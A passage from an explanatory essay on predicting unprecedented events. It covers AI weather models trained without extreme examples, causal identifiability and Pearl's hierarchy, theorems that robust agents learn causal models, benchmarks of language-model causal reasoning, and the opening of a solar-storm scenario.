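Later studies that use probabilities are more favourable to AI. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to every model's forecasts before scoring them. In most cases, the AI models then had more potential to predict extremes than the physics-based ones, and a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on the European Centre's data generally beat HRES on monthly records. The fine-tuning data included the test year, which may have helped. But the operational GraphCast that lost to HRES in the other study had the same advantage, so the ranking seems to depend heavily on how researchers adjust and score the forecasts.

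Probabilistic AI models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, and developers train them to match the whole distribution of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) tested such models on record-breaking heat. It reports that, for extremes, Google DeepMind's GenCast greatly improved on the European Centre's physics-based forecasts, both in probability scores and in the share of events missed. GenCast also performed very similarly to EMOS, a standard statistical correction for ensemble forecasts. This suggests much of the improvement comes from better calibration, which a statistical correction can also give a physics-based ensemble.

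Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to face similar difficulties, since they learn from the same archive. The newer results suggest that their ranking does not apply to every AI model, at least for heat. In a review limited to peer-reviewed comparisons, Messori and colleagues still find that physics-based models generally do better on records. However, few of the 73 studies address records explicitly, and almost all of those few use deterministic models. They add that there are few independent evaluations of probabilistic models.

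A 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe may be enough to justify evacuating a town. If an automated system receives only the average forecast, that information is lost. Some of the danger in muted forecasts can therefore come from how the model's output is passed to the system that uses it.

### An experiment with missing cyclones

Physics-based and AI models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of missing data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by changing the training data of a single model, FourCastNet. They removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 with a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Because stronger cyclones have lower pressure, this removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms, along with a quarter of the data. As a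 control, they trained other networks after removing the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong storms.

They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The networks trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they tended to underestimate it. In forecasts from the network trained without such storms, the pressure drop slowed near the 988-hectopascal limit and the pressure barely went below 980, whereas the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast started from a storm already beyond the limit, this network predicted that the storm would weaken. The forecast seemed to return to the intensities in the training data.

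This failure did not show up in the standard scores. The network trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones. A forecaster could have received the correct location of a Category 5 storm but a predicted intensity of a moderate Category 3, with nothing to indicate that the intensity was wrong.

Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin had a much smaller effect. Networks trained without strong cyclones from either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific still predicted that Category 5 storms in that basin would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the network performed about as well as one trained on all the data. It had evidently learned from strong cyclones in other basins.

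Storms outside the tropics did not make up for the strong tropical cyclones missing from the training data. Many had pressures just as low, but such storms get their energy differently and have a different wind pattern. The network needed examples in which pressure, wind and other atmospheric conditions were related as they are in a strong tropical cyclone. Sun and colleagues tested only one fairly old model and one type of extreme, but their controlled design makes the effect of the missing examples unusually clear.

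### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

The most prominent counterexample is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports 144 millimetres of rain at Dubai Airport in 24 hours, about a year and a half's worth. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares AI forecasts with the ERA5 reanalysis, in which rainfall averaged over an area 100 kilometres across peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast and the European Centre's AI model, AIFS, both forecast more than 50 millimetres, although the highest value for that area in the training data was 33.

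The models may have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they may have used what they had learned from equally heavy storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To distinguish the two, the researchers capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres in the training data, left the data for Dubai unchanged, and retrained GraphCast. If GraphCast had been extrapolating from local storms, its rainfall forecast should hardly have changed. Instead it fell to just above 30 millimetres, while the forecast of the large-scale winds and pressures remained good.

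GraphCast also underpredicted the heaviest rain from similar storms across the northern mid-latitudes. In five storms from 2020 to 2023 with 90 to 100 millimetres of rain, its five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60. Its global training data included rainfall of up to 126 millimetres, so a lack of stronger examples cannot fully explain the shortfall. The researchers attribute some of it to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail. This effect can be large, as in Fuxi's forecasts of the Dubai storm, which peaked at about 25 millimetres five days ahead but 44 one day ahead, above the local maximum in its training data.

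Training data from the whole planet can include kinds of events that have never happened in a particular city. Data from other places helps with local rainfall, and it may help when a robotaxi company moves into a new city. It is much less useful for geomagnetic storms, which affect the whole planet at once.

### Possible repairs

Developers often deal with rare events by giving them more weight in training. This can help with storms that appear a few times in the data, but a storm that never appears contributes nothing to the training loss, whatever its weight. Training data for unprecedented events have to come from outside the historical record.

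One source of extreme examples is simulation with physics-based models, which can generate plausible storms and heatwaves stronger than any observed for developers to add to the archive. In the cyclone experiment, FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms much better when it had trained on strong ones. This supports the idea indirectly, because those training examples were real storms. Sun and colleagues warn that it is difficult to place an artificial cyclone in a realistic global atmosphere without causing unphysical forecasts. They also doubt that generative AI can supply the examples, because nobody has shown that it produces realistic extremes beyond its own training data.

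Another repair is to build physical laws into the model. Developers can design a network that cannot violate a law, or add a penalty to the training error whenever its output does so. Such a penalty can apply even to inputs for which no observations exist, which gives training some control over the region that the data leave open. How much control depends on the law. In a tropical cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the pressure and wind approximately satisfy

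*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

where *g* is gravitational acceleration, *Z* the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the centre, *V* the wind speed around the centre and *f* a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side represents the inward force from the pressure difference, and the right side the outward forces on the circling air.

Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet violated this balance near the centre of the storm whether or not its training data included strong cyclones. The version trained on all the data still forecast the intensity of strong cyclones far better, so the missing balance was probably not the main reason the other version failed. Weak and strong cyclones can satisfy the equation equally well, so enforcing it would make a forecast more consistent but would not help the network predict which of the two will develop.

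Hybrid systems keep a physics-based model and use machine learning to correct or steer it. Messori and colleagues find large and consistent gains from this approach. They cite a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, in which Pangu-Weather supplied a detailed regional physics model with the surrounding large-scale weather. This produced useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the large-scale weather came from a physics-based global model. But most of the evidence concerns extremes already in the archive, and a correction learned from past errors may be wrong when the weather is new. Training on simulations of warmer climates and adding physical constraints remain largely untested on events outside the archive.

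Physics-based models approximate processes too small for their grid, such as individual clouds, and these approximations may work less well in extreme conditions. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend running them alongside AI models. They found that the three AI models tended to make errors on the same records, possibly because all three had learned from the same archive. A physics-based model is therefore a better check on any one of them than the other two are.

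## Why an untried causal chain cannot be read off a record

The networks in the cyclone experiment failed on storms more intense than their training examples. A record can also mislead when every condition in it is mild and well documented but two of them have never occurred together.

### A storm and an outage

Suppose a machine fails on 1 per cent of ordinary days, 5 per cent of days with a storm and 5 per cent of days with a power outage. The record is so long that these rates are practically exact, but it contains no day with both a storm and an outage. An operator wants to know the failure rate on such a day.

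Three models fit the record perfectly but give different failure rates for a storm and an outage together. In an additive model, each adds 4 percentage points to the ordinary rate of 1 per cent, which gives 9 per cent. In a multiplicative model, each makes failure five times as likely, which gives 25 per cent. In the third model, a storm always disables the machine's main system and an outage always disables its backup, so the two together make failure certain. During a storm alone, the machine relies on the backup, which is down 5 per cent of the time. During an outage alone, it relies on the main system, which is also down 5 per cent of the time. On ordinary days, it fails only when both systems are down, which happens 1 per cent of the time.

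Let *s* be 1 on a day with a storm and 0 otherwise, and let *r* do the same for outages. Each model can then take the form

P(failure) = 0.01 + 0.04*s* + 0.04*r* + *d* × *s* × *r*

where *d* is 0 in the additive model, 0.16 in the multiplicative one and 0.91 in the model with a backup. Since *s* × *r* is zero on every day in the record, the value of *d* makes no difference to the fit. Another century of similar data would leave *d* just as open.

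Statistical software will produce an answer anyway. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, predicts about 22 per cent if the analyst leaves out the interaction term. The reported margin of error may be narrow, but it covers only the uncertainty in the three known rates, not the choice of model.

### Identifiability and overlap

A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data, under given assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the data also agree on the quantity. The machine's failure rate in storms without an outage is identifiable from its record, but its failure rate in a storm with an outage is not, because every value from 0 to 100 per cent is compatible with the data. Even an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would leave that rate undetermined.

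The record lacks what statisticians call overlap, or positivity. This condition requires the process that generates the data to give a positive probability to every combination of circumstances that needs a prediction. Here it means P(storm and outage) > 0. Without it, the record contains no days with both a storm and an outage, so the share of those days that end in failure is zero divided by zero.

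Even when overlap holds in principle, a record may be too short to include the combination of interest. If storms and outages each occur on 1 per cent of days, independently of each other, they will coincide about once in 27 years, so a ten-year record has a 69 per cent chance of containing no such day. Even one such day would be valuable, because if the machine survived, that would disprove the model that predicts certain failure. Distinguishing a 9 per cent chance of failure from a 25 per cent chance with reasonable confidence would take about 30 such days.

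### Observing and intervening

Even a record of every combination can mislead about causes. Suppose outages happen mostly in heatwaves, when demand overloads the grid, and the machine fails because it overheats. The record would show a 5 per cent failure rate on outage days even if losing power did the machine no harm. An engineer who cut the power on randomly chosen days would find a rate of about 1 per cent. In the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, the observed rate is P(failure | outage), and the rate when someone causes the outage is P(failure | do(outage)).

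A causal graph represents such a situation with arrows from causes to their direct effects. Here, arrows run from heat to outage and from heat to failure, but not from outage to failure. A structural causal model also includes the mechanisms, as a function for each variable that computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

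*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an intervention creates a combination that the record cannot contain. In medical terms, suppose patients may have either, both or neither of two hidden traits, with all four cases equally common. Doctors treat only patients who have both traits or neither. Patients with the first trait recover with or without treatment. The treatment would help only patients who have the second trait but not the first, and they never receive it. Half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, so the treatment looks useless. If doctors treated everyone, three quarters would recover, yet the record would be the same if the treatment had no effect.

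### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues divide questions about a system into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what tends to occur together, and doing covers the effects of interventions. Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

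By the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of one layer almost always leaves some questions in the layer above unanswered. "Almost always" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because every model has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reach a similar conclusion by a different mathematical method.

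The theorem concerns what remains unknown even with unlimited observations, so it applies whether or not a record has overlap. The storm-and-outage record lacks overlap because it contains no days with both a storm and an outage. Its rates for each condition alone also may not reflect what that condition causes.

Under this theorem, some causal questions can't be answered from observations alone, but others may be. A system can also guess correctly, or learn about the doing layer directly from an experiment. People can also combine observations with assumptions about what causes what. Bareinboim and colleagues show that observations are enough to calculate the effect of any intervention if the causal graph is correct and no two variables in it share an unmeasured cause.

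### How wiring knowledge changes the prediction

That calculation relies on each mechanism continuing to work in the same way when other parts of the system change. If *x* is the intervention and pa*ᵢ* stands for the direct causes of variable *vᵢ*, the probability of an outcome *v* consistent with the intervention is

P(*v* | do(*x*)) = ∏ P(*vᵢ* | pa*ᵢ*)

where the product leaves out the variables on which someone has intervened. Each factor describes how one part responds to its own direct causes. A prediction about a new combination therefore requires data on each part under the inputs it will receive, but the whole combination need not have occurred before.

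Suppose engineers know that storms affect only the main system, that outages affect only the backup, and that the machine fails only when both are down. Suppose also that the main system and the backup fail independently. Let *m* be the probability that the main system is down on an ordinary day and *m*′ the probability in a storm. Let *b* and *b*′ be the probabilities for the backup without and with an outage. The record supplies *mb* = 0.01, *m*′*b* = 0.05 and *mb*′ = 0.05. The failure rate for both together is then

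*m*′*b*′ = (*m*′*b*)(*mb*′)/(*mb*) = 0.05 × 0.05/0.01 = 25 per cent

The same three numbers that permitted any answer now permit only one. Other wiring gives other answers:

| How the machine works | Failure rate in a storm with an outage |
|---|---|
| Storms harm the machine only through surges on the power line, and an outage leaves the line dead | 5% |
| The machine needs two independent parts, and storms affect one while outages affect the other | 8.8% |
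| Main system and independent backup, with storms affecting one and outages the other | 25% |
| Main system and backup sometimes fail from a shared cause; storms always disable one and outages the other | 100% |

The additive and multiplicative models thus correspond, at least approximately, to different mechanisms, so an analyst who chooses between them for statistical convenience is making an unstated guess about which mechanism is at work.

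Independence is the least reliable of these assumptions. In the last row of the table, the main system and the backup are each down on 5 per cent of ordinary days. If they failed independently, both would be down on 0.25 per cent of those days, but in the record both are down on 1 per cent. The excess comes from common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components.

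If engineers know the wiring but cannot assume independence, they can still work out a minimum failure rate, provided that storms and outages never keep a system working that would otherwise be down. Suppose that on one ordinary day out of 100, both the main system and the backup are down. On four other days, only the backup is down, and a storm would make the machine fail by disabling the main system. On another four, only the main system is down, and an outage would make the machine fail by disabling the backup. These are nine different days, so if a storm and an outage struck together, the failure rate would be at least 9 per cent and could be as high as 100 per cent.

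Better logs could narrow this range before a joint event occurs. If the main system goes down in every storm while the backup keeps the machine running, the pattern will appear in a log of each component but not in a log of complete failures alone.

Knowledge of how a system is wired can also be wrong or incomplete. A missing arrow in a causal graph means that one thing has no direct effect on another, which could be false if the two share a cable that nobody drew. Parts may also behave differently under conditions they have never faced. A battery may have lasted through every two-hour outage, but that is little evidence of how it would perform in a two-week one. A solar storm can cause a power failure, so the two will coincide more often than their separate frequencies suggest.

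When only a few mechanisms change, a system with the right causal model could update those and keep the rest. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared two-variable models with the correct causal direction to models with it reversed. The correct model adapted much faster when an intervention changed the cause.

### Whether robust agents need causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent can make good decisions across a sufficiently large set of changes only if it has learned a causal model of its environment. A network trained across a wide range of conditions therefore cannot make good decisions under all those changes by exploiting other regularities alone.

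In this setting, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision. Its utility, or payoff, depends on that decision and on the environment. Regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The environment can shift through local interventions, each of which changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. A mixture applies different interventions with given probabilities.

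If the agent decides optimally under every such mixture, then for almost all decision tasks of this kind its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility, including those the agent can't observe. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model that may omit weak causal links. For small regret, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good decisions.

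The proof looks for the mixture at which the best decision switches. Suppose software decides each morning whether to rely on the machine from the earlier example or hire a replacement. Relying on the machine earns 1 unit if it works and loses 19 if it fails, while a replacement earns nothing. The break-even failure rate is 5 per cent. Someone tells the software that the day will bring both a storm and an outage with probability *q* and will otherwise be ordinary. If *p* is the failure rate with both, the best decision switches when

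0.01(1 − *q*) + *pq* = 0.05

This happens at *q* = 50 per cent if *p* is 9 per cent, at about 17 per cent if *p* is 25 per cent, and at about 4 per cent if failure is certain. Software that makes the best decision for every *q* must have the right value of *p* built into its behaviour, and an observer could recover that value by varying *q*. The full proof repeats this with other mixtures, working backwards from the direct causes of the utility to the causes behind them.

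Richens and Everitt also tested the method in simulation on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables. When they allowed agents a regret of up to 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two available decisions, the method still identified the correct causal structure about 90 per cent of the time.

The theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned but gives no method for training one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. The machine's record does not determine *p*, so no method that relies on that record alone can guarantee the right decision for every *q*. The missing knowledge has to come from another source, such as experiments, engineering drawings or possibly the technical text on which language models train.

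### Objections and later results

The theorem applies only to agents that make good decisions under every mixture of local interventions on every variable in their environment. No real robotaxi or satellite comes close to meeting that condition. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still have some causal knowledge, but the theorem does not establish how much. It also takes the set of variables as fixed, so it does not cover mechanisms that involve an unlisted variable, such as the solar wind for the compass maker of 1850.

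*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the agent in the theorem learns directly which intervention occurred, whereas real agents have to infer this from their sensors. One of the paper's authors replied that coping with an unknown shift is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must also have learned the causal model. The reply is logically sound, but it applies the theorem to even more capable agents, and fewer real systems qualify. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses the practical problem by starting from a causal model and having the agent keep probabilities for both the state of the world and the shift that may have occurred.

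The same LessWrong post argues that "world model" is a misleading term for what the theorem proves. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but the agent need not have a separate component that represents the world or use that model to make them. An engineer who inspected a robust network might therefore find nothing that looks like a causal graph.

The original proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the part of the environment that affects its payoff. This assumption holds for a weather forecaster but not for most vehicles and robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

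Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace shifts with goals. They consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to *n* subgoals, with a success probability at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its behaviour determines the probability *P* of each transition from one state to another with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

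This guarantee may not cover rare transitions. With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for a transition with a probability of one half. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the permitted error is about 15 times the probability, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn some low-probability transitions. They also assume that the environment's rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out the permanent loss of a satellite.

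*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirements further. Its theorems need only low average regret over a set of prediction tasks, and some of them cover agents that observe only part of their environment. This makes the results more realistic, but a low average can hide a large error on a rare task, as it did in weather forecasting. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test. The software that decides whether to rely on the machine could therefore have no regret on any day in the record and still use 9 per cent for *p* when the true figure is 100 per cent.

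## How far language models can reason about events no text describes

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Its training text may include sources outside the machine's operating record, such as the machine's manual, textbooks on power engineering and accounts of past solar storms. The model could work out from the manual that a storm and an outage together stop the machine, even if nobody has ever written that down. Researchers disagree about whether language models draw such conclusions or only repeat ones they have read.

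### Two views of what text teaches

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) is sceptical that language models can reason about causes. It argues that they can learn causal facts that people have already established and written down, even though the causal hierarchy theorem seems to rule out learning about causes from observations alone. For example, a researcher can infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, but anyone can also read in an encyclopedia that air gets colder with height. A language model learns in the second way, by picking up correlations between statements about causes. On this account, it answers correctly where the text is correct, repeats the text's mistakes elsewhere, and has nothing to draw on for a causal chain that nobody has described.

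A language model predicts each word from the words before it. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that word order is a poor guide to the order of events, because writers often mention an effect before its cause. They concede that a vast training text can make up for this, because it expresses the same fact in many different ways.

The more hopeful view is that text also contains physics and engineering, which apply to cases nobody has listed. For example, the law that gives the voltage induced by a changing magnetic field also covers power lines not yet built. *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024), a survey, cites work by Kıcıman and colleagues as evidence that language models have developed some ability to reason. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Bauer and colleagues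 thought that models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, as a group of experts might, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily or support high-stakes decisions that require precision.

Both views predict that a model will correctly answer questions settled in its training text, but they differ on questions that require it to combine facts no text combines. Even then, a model may be partly reciting and partly reasoning, as when it learns a general pattern from descriptions of thousands of backup systems and applies it to a new machine. An engineer mainly needs to know whether the pattern still works when the case is unfamiliar.

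### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Researchers can test this by changing a rule in a task that models already do well. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks, including two-digit addition. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 but 62 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned how carrying works should get both right.

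GPT-4, prompted to work step by step, solved 98.2 per cent of arithmetic problems correctly in base 10 and 38.6 per cent in base 9. It could usually name the next number in base 9 when asked to count, so it had not simply overlooked the instruction. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. GPT-4 judged whether chess openings were legal with 87.8 per cent accuracy, but with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped, its accuracy fell to 53.6 per cent, barely better than guessing.

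The models still did better than chance on most altered tasks, and higher scores on the ordinary version generally went with higher scores on the altered one, so Wu and colleagues did not conclude that the models only recite. Worked examples also helped a great deal, and 16 of them raised GPT-4's accuracy in base-9 addition to 88.4 per cent.

These results are three years old, and the models have improved a great deal since. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar weakness in some newer but small models. In one altered problem, addition comes before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 would be 20 instead of 14, but the model still used the ordinary order. The accuracy of a model with about 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training) fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent on a set of problems with altered premises. The largest models might do much better, but it is worth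 checking for this mistake in any system that has to reason through a disaster. Software that keeps treating satellite positions as accurate during a geomagnetic storm is also applying a rule that no longer holds.

### Formal questions about causes

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark that removes subject knowledge by using letters as variable names. It has about 208,000 questions on systems of two to six variables. A question might state that A and B each correlate with C, that A is independent of B and that there are no hidden variables, and then propose that A directly causes C. This proposal is valid because if C caused either A or B, then A and B would correlate with each other, so A and B must both directly cause C. A proposal counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits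 the statements, so the benchmark tests reasoning about identifiability.

Most of the proposals are invalid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would be right about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the valid proposals without accepting many invalid ones. GPT-4 scored 29.1, against 20.4 for random guessing. Further training on the benchmark's own questions raised another model's score to 94.7, but it dropped to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the proposals, evidently because the model had learned the wording along with the logic.

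Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer do far better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini a prompt that set out a standard algorithm for the task, and the model scored 66.3. When they split the algorithm into four prompts and passed the result of each stage to the next, it scored 83.8. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 64.6 to 79.8 in the same way. So by 2025 models could carry out this kind of inference fairly well when researchers supplied the method and split it into steps. In an unprecedented event, however, a person or system must first recognise which method applies.

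CLadder, another benchmark from 2023, adds numbers. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each item starts from a causal graph and a query, a program computes the correct yes-or-no answer, and a template turns everything into a short story. One question might be whether treating people would raise their chance of recovery, given that the treatment affects recovery and that 40 per cent of untreated patients and 70 per cent of treated ones recover. Because a program can generate new items at will, a model can't simply have memorised the answers.

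It can, however, learn the patterns the program follows. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that many items like this one can be answered by comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as question length and the presence of certain words. They also tried CounterBench, a similar but independent question set on which guessing scores 50 per cent.

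| Model | Accuracy on CLadder | Accuracy on CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 79.1% |

Clarke and colleagues also deleted the causal graph and the background conditions from the CLadder items. This makes the items unanswerable in principle, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. In one item, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the researchers removed the word "hard" from "hard-working". The researchers think the models probably saw CLadder data in training and learned its patterns. Exposure can have this effect, since four open models that started at 52 to 64 per cent accuracy all exceeded 94 per cent after training on 16,000 examples.

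This is strong evidence that CLadder scores don't prove causal reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the models can't reason, since a capable reasoner may also use a shortcut that gives the right answer. The CounterBench results are also hard to interpret, because the researchers asked for one-word answers, which may have lowered the models' scores, and the random forest's score of 79 per cent suggests that CounterBench has surface patterns of its own.

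### Backups and hidden conditions

*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small test that includes a case similar to a machine with a backup. Event C leads to D, and D leads to E. Event A would also bring about E by another route, but C blocks that route. Both C and A occur, and the model has to name the earliest cause of E. The usual answer is C alone, since A is like a backup that never switched on. The distinction matters because someone who confuses an active system with an idle backup will misjudge what happens when the active one fails. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model, gave fully correct answers 14 times out of 25, and o3-mini did so twice. The prompts told the models to leave out their reasoning, and the marking followed one definition of a cause, which other philosophers might dispute. The models are also well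 out of date.

Disasters also require people to infer conditions they can't see. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests this with short computer programs. Given a program's result, the model must work out the hidden input behind it, change one thing and predict the new outcome. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, larger versions were better at the arithmetic and at running the code, but not at planning these steps. On three of the four tasks, the 7-billion-parameter version was rated higher at inferring the hidden input than the 32-billion-parameter version. If the same holds for newer models, greater size alone would not make them better at diagnosing a failure with a hidden cause.

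### Questions written after the training cutoff

The tests so far use artificial problems. Chi and colleagues instead wrote questions about real events. They built their test, CausalProbe-2024, from news published after 1 January 2024, later than the training data of all four models they tested. Each item has a background passage and a multiple-choice question about the cause or result of something in it. The harder version includes false causes meant to mislead.

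Chi and colleagues give an example of a model failing on an unusual case. Asked to predict the effect of turning railway stations into social hubs, it answered that public transport would become more accessible, which is a plausible effect of most railway projects but has little to do with this one. On the hard questions, Claude 3 Opus, then one of the best models, scored below 70 per cent, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters got about half right. All four models did worse than on older benchmarks. Chi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to how new the material was, because the news stories use everyday language and few technical concepts.

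However, the misleading answers may explain part of the drop. New text may also describe a familiar kind of event. A report on a flood in February 2024 postdates the training data, but the flood may have had the same causes as a hundred earlier ones. A model could do well on such questions and still fail on a new combination of causes. The test will also soon be out of date, since later models may have trained on the same news.

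### Learning from feedback

In all of these tests, the model answers without finding out whether it was right. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead puts an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it can act, see what happens and adapt. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best leading model at the test's release in March 2026 scored 0.50 per cent, as rescored in April. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects models to the environments. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material available to the model as it works.

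These scores are hard to reconcile with the strongest sceptical view, because a system that could only repeat causal statements from its training text should not do well in an environment whose rules it has to discover. However, the environments may have been more familiar in September than in March, because developers had six months to train models on similar ones. The gap between the two September scores also suggests that success depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

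A real disaster offers much less feedback than a game, partly because a bad move may destroy the machine, such as a satellite in a solar storm, rather than just lose a turn. If each attempt carries a 10 per cent risk of destroying the machine, it has only about a 19 per cent chance of surviving 16 attempts, the number of worked examples that GPT-4 had in base 9. Feedback may also come too late to help, as when a battery seems to cope with an outage until it runs out. When one event strikes a whole fleet, all its vehicles make their first attempt at about the same time, so they have little chance to learn from each other's mistakes.

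### Proposing hazards for experts to check

Language models may be most useful before a disaster, when experts have time to check their suggestions. An engineer could give a model the design of a machine and ask how it might fail in a storm. Some wrong suggestions would be acceptable, because an expert could reject each one in a few minutes and a good one could reveal a causal chain that the designers missed. None of the benchmarks above measures how well models find such failures, because researchers set the problem in each one.

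Measuring it takes at least three numbers: how many of the model's suggestions are valid, how many of those are new to the experts, and how many real hazards the model missed. The last is the hardest to obtain, because nobody has a complete list. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete samples, and their method gives a rough answer. Suppose the experts list 40 valid hazards, the model lists 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The model has then found 25 of the experts' 40, or 62.5 per cent. If it finds the same share of all hazards, its 50 imply a total of

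40 × 50/25 = 80

Together the two lists contain 65 different hazards, so about 15 would remain undiscovered.

This estimate assumes that the experts and the model find hazards independently, which is doubtful because the model has learned from the same textbooks and accident reports as the experts. Both will tend to list the well-known hazards and miss the obscure ones, so their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of how many hazards remain unfound will be too low. Engineers make a similar mistake when they assume that separately written programs fail independently.

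It is also hard to establish that a model's suggestion was not already in its training data. If a current model warns that solar storms can set off magnetic mines, it may be drawing on accounts of August 1972. A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text from before that date. If that model could work out from a description of the firing circuit and a textbook on geomagnetism how a solar storm could set off the mines, as happened off Hon La, it would have derived a causal chain that the mines' designers had missed. It would be trained on far less text than a current model, so a failure would be weak evidence about what current models can do.

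## How a solar storm and an infrastructure failure combine

No severe solar storm has yet struck a country that relies on satellite navigation, mobile data and driverless vehicles. There is evidence of varying quality for most of the steps by which a storm could strand an autonomous machine. People have observed some of the effects in real storms, and models predict others by extrapolating from smaller storms. The remaining effects and the full sequence are conjecture, meaning that they are physically plausible but have no documented case.

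*Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026) sets out a reasonable worst case for each effect on Britain, focusing on events expected once in 100 years. A severe spell could last about two weeks, roughly the time a large active region on the Sun takes to cross the side facing Earth. The order, size and duration of the effects within that spell are extremely hard to predict, so the hours described below are one plausible sequence among many. The figures describe the conditions equipment would face and leave out protective measures such as backup technologies, so a well-protected machine could do much better than they suggest.

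### The first hour: radio

X-rays from a solar flare reach Earth in about eight minutes, at the same time as the light that reveals the flare, so nobody can see the flare early enough to warn of them. They ionise the air 60 to 90 kilometres up. This layer then absorbs shortwave radio signals, which normally travel beyond the horizon by bouncing off higher layers. The British worst-case scenario is a total shortwave blackout lasting two or three hours across the daylit side of the Earth at low and middle latitudes. An autonomous ship or aircraft that uses shortwave as a backup for its satellite link would lose that backup.

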